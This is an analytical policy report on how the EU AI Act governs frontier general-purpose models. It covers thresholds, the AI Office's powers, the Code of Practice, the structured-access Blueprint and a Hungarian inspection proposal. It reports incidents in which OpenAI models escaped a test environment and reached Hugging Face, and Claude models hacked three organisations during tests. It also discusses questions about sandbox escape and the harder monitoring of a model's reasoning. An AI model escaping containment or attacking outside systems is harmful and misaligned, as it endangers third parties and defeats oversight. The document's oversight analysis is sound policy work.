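The AI Office could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Act therefore covers more dangers than the American review scheme of June 2026, which concerns only cyber capabilities.

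### Duties on the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

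Specialised biology models may fall outside these rules altogether. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins and could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. Training ESM3 took about a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it, but only if it counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a test for this, and ESM3 generates protein sequences and structures. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. However, the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could adopt a wider reading without a new law.

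Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they often know early that a model will meet the threshold. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The developer can then ask the Commission to reconsider, as the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* set out. Brussels learns from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but the developer need not disclose in it whether the model can hack into a power station.

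Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk.

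A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the Act sets no level of danger at which work must stop. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that decision.

### From a question to a recall

If the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe can take over hospital networks, and that its developer barely tested for this, the office can use Article 91 to request the developer's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

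If a developer's answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer's answers were adequate. The developer must give the evaluators access, through the API that customers use or by other technical means, and the office can ask for source code. These powers are stronger than those of CAISI and the British institute, which test only what developers agree to send.

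Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A recall would work well for a hosted model, but if the weights were already public, the developer could only stop distributing them.

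Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for breaching the safety duties, refusing to answer a request, giving misleading information, denying access to a model or ignoring an order to fix it. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

This procedure would have protected Anthropic far more in June than the American export order did, because the company would have received reasons and probably a chance to negotiate. But requests, replies and tests could take months while attackers used a newly discovered bypass. The Act does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, so the Commission might be able to act faster in an emergency, though it has not yet tried.

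### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires "adequate" security and tests that reflect the state of the art, but does not define either. Independent experts filled in the details in the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that do not sign must show this in another way.

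Developers who sign the safety and security chapter promise to send the AI Office a Model Report when they put a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, the safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it. The office therefore gets an explanation of the release decision without having to ask, which the Act's text does not clearly guarantee.

The Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, whose reports the developer must pass on to the AI Office. The developer still chooses and pays the evaluators, which is also a weakness of the American plan for company-appointed auditors. A developer is exempt if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the rule, which is one reason the Commission plans EU evaluation capacity for 2027. The European Commission's *Requirements for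 qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what makes an evaluator competent and independent.

The Code's most relevant passage on restricted release is a measure that lists possible safeguards. The European Commission notes that these include "staging the access to the model", so a programme such as Project Glasswing can count towards a developer's legal duty to reduce risk. But developers can choose other safeguards instead, and the Code does not require them to include European partners at any stage.

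The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A developer has five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*), but it has the same duties under the Act as the signatories.

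### The first requests for information

The AI Office's first serious case arose just before it could enforce the Act. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. OpenAI notified the Commission under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, nonetheless complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

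The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in dealings with the office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. In October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty companies had received them on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*.

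The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The office also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluators should work. Virkkunen said that advanced models had become hard to assess and that good evaluations need skilled people and enough time.

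On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission has not disclosed what was missing. It is also unclear whether the companies received a separate request about the incidents. Speaking in Dublin that day, Virkkunen described the requests in the same terms as the August questions, so they may be the same.

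A formal request can get more information than a voluntary report because the regulator chooses the questions. A company might describe in detail how a model escaped but leave out how often its staff had seen smaller escapes. If the AI Office asks for that number under Article 91, the company risks a fine for an incomplete answer.

The requests had a mild title, "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about AI systems that the office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have risked a fine by ignoring the questions.

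By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. It said several had complied, but did not name them. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, how well developers can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. The panel met again on 23 November. By early December, the Commission appears to have announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine in either case. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in the three months after the August requests.

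### Does the Act reach a withheld model?

Governments often most want to know about the models that developers hold back, but the Act covers these less clearly than models on general sale. Its duties depend on "placing on the market", which the European Union (2024) defined as first making a model available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

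Lawyers can read these provisions narrowly, as rules about products for sale, or broadly, as rules about dangers to Europe:

| How the developer uses the model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it to a few European partners | Covered, unless the partners are only helping to test it | Covered |
| Offers it only outside the EU | Not covered | Covered if it causes harm in the EU market |
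| Uses it only inside the company | Not covered | Covered if it supports a product, affects people's rights or escapes |

A model that only a few European partners use is probably on the EU market, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Project Glasswing reportedly reached several EU countries in June. If a power company in one of them used Mythos Preview to search its code, Anthropic had probably placed the model on the EU market, even though the public could not buy it. The partners were using the model to repair real software and would have to pay once their credits ran out, so this looks more like a service than a test of an unfinished model, though Anthropic might argue otherwise. ENISA's negotiated access is less clear, because giving a public agency trial access to a model might not be a commercial activity.

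The narrow reading is stronger for a model offered only outside Europe. All of Glasswing's named partners in April were American. Some have European offices, and if staff there used the model, lawyers could argue about whether that counted as use on the EU market. If they didn't use it, Anthropic could say it had supplied nothing in Europe.

The duty to notify is harder to interpret. The two-week period starts when a model meets the computing threshold, or when the developer learns that it will, not when the model goes on sale. On one reading, Anthropic had to notify Brussels about Mythos Preview before offering it to anyone. On another, a developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe would not have to notify Brussels at all, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before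 they are placed on the market.

The model comes back under the Act if its developer builds it into a product that it offers in the EU. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, such a model counts as on the market. For example, if a Dutch company bought Anthropic's code-scanning service, Anthropic would have to meet the Act's duties for Mythos 5, which does the scanning, even though the customer couldn't send requests to the model directly.

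Recital 97 also states that the duties do not apply if a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. An unreleased model that summarises a company's meetings would probably be exempt. The exemption would be doubtful if the same model wrote the code that kept the company's public chatbot running. A court would have to decide how essential the work was, and a recital can guide the court's interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself.

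The summer's break-ins raise the question of whether the Act applies when an internal test causes harm outside. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the office would not apply the rules during testing. But the official thought the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told AFP much the same, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

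The text offers some support for this. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which suggests that what happens during development can matter. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exemption for testing also seems intended to let researchers work freely in the laboratory, and a model's attack on a stranger's servers falls outside that purpose.

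Other lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, Constantin reports. The exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on where the damage occurs. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a commercial supply of the models, because the company was a victim and not a customer. The legislators also could have written a rule for models based on effects in Europe, but they wrote one only for AI systems. The Act applies to providers of those systems outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

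Four members of the European Parliament accepted the narrow reading in September, when they wrote that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing and leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. One of them, Brando Benifei, was among the law's main architects. They were campaigning to close what they saw as gaps in the law, so they had a reason to emphasise this one. Benifei also told AFP that the Act had anticipated such incidents. The four members also regretted that the EU had dropped its planned rules on liability for damage caused by AI, which could have helped victims claim compensation without having to show that the model was on the market.

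The narrow reading fits the wording better, but European judges also give considerable weight to a law's purpose, so the Commission might still win. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and that could take years. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would have strong reason to challenge it in court.

The Commission may be able to get its answers without settling this. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe and must protect them from theft and attack. Asking how a company isolates its tests also helps the office judge how well the company protects the models already on sale. That may be why the August requests covered security in general. This approach would not work with a developer that sells nothing in the EU.

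### Limits on enforcement

In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July, the Commission announced another 38 people for the office. If 40 specialists divided their time equally among ten leading developers, four people would have to read each developer's reports, question its tests and keep up with a new model every month or two.

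People also disagree about how the office should use its staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bertuzzi that the office should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped it would avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. His Irish colleague Michael McNamara worried the Trump administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. If the Commission fears retaliation, it might hesitate to fine a developer even when it has a strong case.

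Many EU countries are late in setting up the national authorities that oversee AI systems, and the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, acknowledges the delays. The delays affect frontier models only indirectly, because the Commission supervises those models itself. But a national authority may be the first to hear that a hospital's software has started to behave dangerously. Where no authority is working yet, the AI Office might never learn that a model caused the problem.

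The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A French intelligence agency could arrange its own access to an American model without telling Brussels, and the AI Office could not order the agency to share what it learned. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, but unlike the American testers, it cannot count on secret intelligence to help interpret them.

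American law could also conflict with the Act. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, Anthropic could not legally give a foreign agency access to a model that Article 92 required it to open for inspection. Criminal penalties in the United States would probably concern the company more than a European fine. The Commission could order the model off the market, but Anthropic would already have switched it off to comply with the American order. This conflict has not yet arisen because Commerce withdrew its order a month before the Commission's powers took effect.

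Even with full access, the AI Office depends heavily on standards that developers write for themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task, the testers could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, a cautious choice because it may overstate the danger. Another developer could count them as failures and report a much safer-looking score for a similar model. Martino Lena also notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements would not settle whether that decision was acceptable.

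She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and why. The office could then compare companies and ask why one had been more lenient than the rest. This would be useful even with a small staff. But the comparison would not show which decisions to reject, and a regulator that wants to withdraw a model will eventually need its own standard.

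### What a legal right changes

The British institute could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1. In a similar dispute over a model on the EU market, the AI Office could set a deadline and fine the company for refusing access. In a June reply to the European Parliament, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory.

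This right may extend to some restricted versions of a model. Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, and the Act regulates models as well as the products built from them. If Fable 5.2 is on sale in Europe, the AI Office has a good argument that it can examine the underlying model without the public safeguards. Anthropic might object that the office had not shown it could keep such access secure, but Anthropic could not refuse just because Mythos is unavailable to the public.

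Few developers would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid these demands. The possible fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot make it negligible by selling little in Europe. These incentives also seem to work before the Commission can impose a fine. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic informed it about the break-ins, perhaps partly because they knew that it would soon be able to fine them.

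Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets because companies will need time to comply with the rules. If comparable open-weight models follow about five months after the leading models, a four-week delay would use up nearly a fifth of the time in which European defenders have better tools than most attackers. The AI Office could shorten the delay by reviewing developers' plans before launch.

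The EU's market power is also least useful for gaining access to the most restricted models. If a developer already kept its strongest model for American partners, it would lose little from an EU ban on that model, and European companies would be no closer to using it.

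## The Commission's plan for structured access

The AI Office can inspect a model or order it off the market, but it cannot make a developer offer the model to a European power company. On 7 July 2026, a week after the United States lifted its export order on Anthropic's models, the European Commission proposed a voluntary approach to access. Its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence promises a "European Blueprint for structured access", with guidance on how developers can let European organisations use models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commission and ENISA have until the end of 2026 to write it.

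The Record calls the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure. It also reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen telling journalists that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules and would not propose new legislation with the plan. The Commission states in the plan that the Blueprint will not create new obligations for developers, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

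### What the Blueprint should cover

The Commission wants separate criteria for different types of organisation: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. The Blueprint should also explain how to identify these organisations. A national authority can easily confirm that a company runs a power grid, for example, while a developer in California may struggle to. The list omits the volunteers who maintain open-source software, though the Commission offers it only as examples. The plan also doesn't explain how to ration access if, for instance, thousands of European organisations meet the criteria but a developer admits only fifty.

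Organisations would also have to meet security conditions, which the Commission has not yet specified. Conditions strict enough to satisfy a developer could exclude a small hospital, which might then have to hire a security company that has access.

Developers would be expected to tell the EU about their access programmes in advance. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced Project Glasswing. With three weeks' notice, the Commission could have decided which EU body should receive the model, which it was still considering in May. The AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission of their most powerful models, but not to disclose who will have access to them.

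Organisations with access would then share what they learn. A bank could tell others which kinds of flaw a model finds reliably and how many of the model's reports are false. Large American banks similarly shared lessons from Mythos with smaller banks in the spring.

The Commission and the member states will also explore buying access jointly. Price is probably not the main obstacle for a large company, since Anthropic's thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000. Joint buying would help hospitals with small budgets more. A large group of buyers might also negotiate better terms, such as a notice period before a developer ends their access.

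Finally, the Blueprint should set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access, as the US government did in June. The plan doesn't list these measures, but another part of it suggests one. The Commission aims to offer computing time for running AI models in cyber defence at its AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to European supercomputers. An open-weight model on one of these machines would keep working if the United States repeated its June order. But it would be weaker than the model it replaced, by about five months of progress if Kimi K3 is representative.

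### Two ways to test models

The plan includes two testing projects with different purposes:

| | Evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How dangerous is the model, and do its safeguards work? | How well does the model do a particular defensive job? |
| Run by | The winner of a Commission call | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service |
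| Main users | Developers and the AI Office | Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Planned for | 2027 | End of 2026 |

Participants in the testing platform will bring their own tools and model access keys, and pay their own costs. The platform will not supply models, so a hospital that Anthropic has turned down could not try Mythos there. It would provide a safe place to work, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attack a copy of a hospital's systems. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges before building new ones, and companies that lend theirs may receive a summary of the results. ENISA would decide who can use the platform and combine the participants' findings, so that hospitals would not each have to discover the same weakness in a model.

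The evaluation capacity would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and possibly in other fields, such as biology, and warn the EU when it finds a new risk. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice could use it for the outside tests the Code requires. However, the capacity would not certify models, so a good result would not prove that a developer complies with the AI Act. Developers could also choose a different evaluator, so the capacity would have to attract them with skill and speed, and it might be tempted to be lenient.

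The European Commission expects the capacity to be operational in 2027. As of July, the Commission had not specified which models the capacity would assess or which benchmarks it would use, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*.

### Repairing software

Access to a model that finds flaws helps little if nobody repairs them. The European Commission writes that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. The Commission therefore plans a competition, the EU Grand Challenge, to develop an AI system that helps security teams throughout the repair process.

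ENISA will prepare the EU's vulnerability database for more reports. The Commission also wants EU-wide guidance on which flaws to fix first, since a manufacturer may have hundreds of reports to handle and a hospital dozens of updates to install. Member states should revise their policies on how people report the flaws they find and when they publish them. They can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that helps with large attacks, to scan for weaknesses before an attack.

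The most practical proposal concerns open-source software. The Commission cites figures from the software security company Black Duck, which found open-source components in 98% of the codebases it examined. It also found at least one high-risk or critical vulnerability in 89% of codebases in the energy sector and 88% in health care. Many of these flaws may be hard to exploit, but the figures show that many organisations depend on other people to fix the software they use.

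ENISA will list important open-source components and match their maintainers with sponsors in a pilot campaign planned for late 2026. A sponsor could be a government, a manufacturer or a grid operator, and could lend skilled staff or provide AI tools. Three months of an engineer's help could be more useful to an overworked volunteer than the model credits that Anthropic offers. But sponsorship is voluntary, so a company that uses a free component can leave the sponsoring to others.

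### An illustrative case: a grid operator applies

Suppose a fictional Slovenian grid operator wants to know whether an attacker in its office network could reach the computers that control its substations. The second half of this example is based on the Commission's outline of the Blueprint, which may change.

Under Anthropic's October rules, an authorised attack on a critical system requires the company's highest level of access. The system's operator applies for up to 25 users and waits for an in-depth review that involves the US government and has no target date. Slovenia's authorities have no formal part in the decision. If the operator also wants to use OpenAI's model, it has to apply again under different rules. Once it has access, it must build a safe copy of its network for the test. If the US government then orders Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, the operator has to stop,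 even if the test is unfinished.

Under the Blueprint, ENISA would know about the programme before it opened. Slovenia's cybersecurity authority would confirm that the company runs the grid and meets the common security conditions, and both developers could rely on that confirmation. While waiting to test a copy of its own network, the operator could use its own access key to try the model on a simulated substation on the ENISA platform. If the model got in through a maintenance contractor's account, the operator could, without describing its own network, warn other grid companies to check their contractors' accounts. If the operator lost access to the model, an EU contingency plan might help it switch to another developer's model or to an open-weight one.

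In both versions, Anthropic and the US government still decide whether the operator gets Anthropic's model. The Blueprint would mainly reduce the work before that decision. If 200 European organisations each applied to five developers, the developers would have to check identities and security arrangements 1,000 times. National authorities could instead check each organisation once, for a total of 200 checks, and the developers could review the results. Anthropic was already missing its two-week target for reviewing applications to attack less critical systems, so it would have a reason to accept help.

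### Progress by December 2026

The Blueprint appears not to have been published as of early December, less than four weeks before its deadline. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November, describes the Blueprint, the testing platform and the Grand Challenge as future work. European organisations still cannot read the Commission's criteria for access, although in July it criticised developers for not being open about theirs.

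The call for applicants to run the evaluation capacity does not appear to have opened, and no organisation is publicly known to have applied. The AI Office has appointed a Capgemini group to develop cyber tests. This group seems to be separate from the planned capacity, but it could give the office some of the same expertise sooner. ITPro suggests that the group's work could eventually lead to mandatory audits before release, though these would probably require a new law.

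The AI Office is also working on standards for outside evaluators. On 27 November it announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving independent evaluators, over an extended period, much the same access to a developer's models, staff and documents as employees have. The evaluators could examine models that the developer uses only internally, and the records of how those models behaved.

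The office has asked experts how long such evaluators should stay, who should grade them, and when a developer may delay or censor their findings. It may also discuss whether evaluators should have to rotate or observe a waiting period to protect their independence. The answers will affect how much people can trust the evaluation capacity. The AI Office is still asking these questions a month before the year the capacity is due to open.

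### Is guidance enough?

Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and argues that negotiating for access exposes the EU's dependence on American technology. This criticism is largely right, because a developer can agree with the Blueprint's criteria and still give access only to American companies.

The Commission could use the Code of Practice to encourage developers to cooperate. The Code already lists staged access as a possible safeguard, and the Commission intends the Blueprint to complement the Code's approach to reducing risk. If the AI Office treated a programme that followed the Blueprint as good evidence that a developer had limited misuse, the developer would find it easier to satisfy the regulator. The Commission has not promised this. Developers also have commercial reasons to admit European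 customers, as OpenAI showed in May when it offered its cyber model to European companies and public bodies.

A binding duty to give access would cause other problems. A developer with unfinished safeguards might have to choose between giving European organisations access and meeting its duty under the AI Act to reduce risk. It could also decide not to offer the model in Europe. Guidance is therefore a reasonable way to start, but it would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the US government caused that and the Blueprint is addressed to developers. The plan leaves relations with other governments to diplomacy, in the G7 and elsewhere.

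Europe's own security arrangements are another weak point and had already contributed to ENISA's long wait for Mythos. Europe also lacks a public testing laboratory with the money and reputation of Britain's AI Security Institute, and the action plan gives no budget or staff numbers for the evaluation capacity or the testing platform.

The EU could still be trusted with some restricted models. ENISA already has access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But these models run on the developers' servers, and protecting an account is easier than protecting model weights. The EU would need stronger security to test models with their safeguards removed, or to use secret information about weapons in its tests.

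Embedded evaluation could avoid part of this problem, because European experts would work inside the developer's systems and the EU would not have to guard its own copy of the model. However, the developer could still limit what the experts saw. American export law could also restrict their access, since the June order covered foreigners working in the United States.

Wider access also gives thieves more accounts to steal. Euronews (2026) reports that, according to US security agencies, Mythos needed a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems. To keep the overall risk the same in a programme with four times as many organisations, each would have to be about a quarter as likely to lose control of an account. Common security conditions might achieve some of that reduction, especially if the authorities checked that organisations still met them after joining.

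Stolen results may be harder to deal with than stolen accounts, because a list of weaknesses in a power grid stays useful to an attacker until engineers repair them all. ENISA plans to combine findings from many organisations, which could make the combined findings an attractive target. ENISA could reduce the danger by collecting data on how well the models performed and leaving details of the flaws with the organisations concerned.

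These flaws remain if European defenders are denied access, and attackers may soon find them with an open-weight model. The risk of a leak therefore has to be compared with the risk of leaving the grid untested. Access is probably safer for a company that can secure its accounts and repair the flaws it finds.

### Should Europe build its own frontier models?

The Commission's most ambitious answer to American control is to build European frontier models. Virkkunen argued in July that Europe could not rely only on foreign suppliers for capabilities critical to its security. She said that building such models would be expensive but that not building them would cost even more, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. On 30 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that if Europe relied on foreign AI, "others will decide what we get", as Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe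 to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports.

The European Commission expects this to require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The claim that failing to build the models would cost more cannot be checked, because the Commission does not estimate that cost. Much less money is available so far. In July, the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the programme at €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed. Bidding closes on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

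European countries have also agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a joint research laboratory with public and private funding. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. Meta invested far more than this, and its models still trailed the leading ones. A small laboratory might find a cheaper method, but a plan that depends on this is risky.

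More money may follow. In late November, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*. This appears to be the fund that the action plan announced to attract private capital. In the same month, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists called for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. They warned that anything left out of the current negotiations would not exist before 2035, as IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports. They named no sum, and many of them run companies that could benefit.

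Even a successful European model would depend on foreign suppliers. Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips would still be American, so the US government could restrict the next delivery. That would be less abrupt than the June shutdown, because chips already installed in Europe would keep working. A European developer could also continue to serve European hospitals during a dispute with Washington.

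The expense of frontier models is hard to justify for cyber defence alone. European organisations can already run open-weight models on their own computers, and the Commission advises them to start using such models now. A model five months out of date can still find many old flaws, and much of the delay in 2026 came from repairing flaws after they were found. The EU is spending €200 million on AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI itself, under two of its main programmes in the current budget period. If frontier models would cost at least €200 billion, a thousandth of that would double this spending.

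The case for European models is stronger if they also serve the wider economy and defence. It is also stronger if foreign companies stop publishing weights, because Europe could then lose both its access to the best American models and the open-weight models it would fall back on. That is a serious risk over ten years, but a laboratory that opens in 2027 will do little to help a grid operator that needs to test its network this winter.

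The EU's first large project also conflicts with restricted release. In June, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters and make it openly available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training it on about 4.2 trillion tokens would reach the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Its developers would then have to assess whether publishing it was safe. If the model became good enough to replace Mythos for European defenders, it would also be available to attackers.

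## Proposals for joint inspection and an international agreement

In October 2026, Hungary proposed that EU experts work inside AI laboratories while developers are still building and testing their models. Its discussion paper calls this group the Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST. The Hungarian news site 444 reports that the experts could assess a model's risks and slow or stop its development if they considered it too dangerous. The Commission's July action plan does not go this far, because its evaluators would have no power over how a company trains a model. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, also wants the EU to initiate an international agreement. By early December, the EU had adopted neither proposal.

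### How the Hungarian team would work

According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary wants evaluators who have passed security checks in advance, and a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that laboratories would have to admit the evaluators.

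If the team had been at OpenAI in July, before the company's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, an evaluator could have learned that the models were running with reduced safeguards and asked how the engineers had isolated them. If the answer had been unconvincing, the team could have postponed the test. But OpenAI believed the environment was sealed, and an outsider might have believed it too. Once the models were out, OpenAI would have called a contact point, which could have warned other companies that host AI models in Europe.

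Evaluators who are present during development can also see failed experiments, or a model that starts behaving differently during training. Developers can change course more easily at that stage than after promising customers a release date. The team could examine models that a company never sells, which the AI Act may not cover.

Placing six evaluators at each of ten leading developers would take 60 people, and the AI Office's whole safety unit had just over 40 in June. The contact points would be cheaper, but they could confuse developers, who must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU also has EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities for large cyber crises. A company whose model has escaped needs one number to call, so it might be simpler to give the AI Office a desk staffed at night and let it alert the national authorities.

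### The law it would need

The AI Office can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but its powers mainly concern models on the EU market. Giving a team the power to halt a training run would probably require a new law or an amendment to the AI Act.

The Commission would have to propose the law, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to approve it. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and Poland, whose ministers have been unenthusiastic about European action of this kind, have about 27% of the population. They could block the law with two more countries that together had a little over 8%.

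EU case law also limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to outside bodies, so the experts would probably recommend a stop and leave the Commission to order it. The company could challenge the order in court. National governments issue security clearances, so each would have some control over which of its citizens could join the team.

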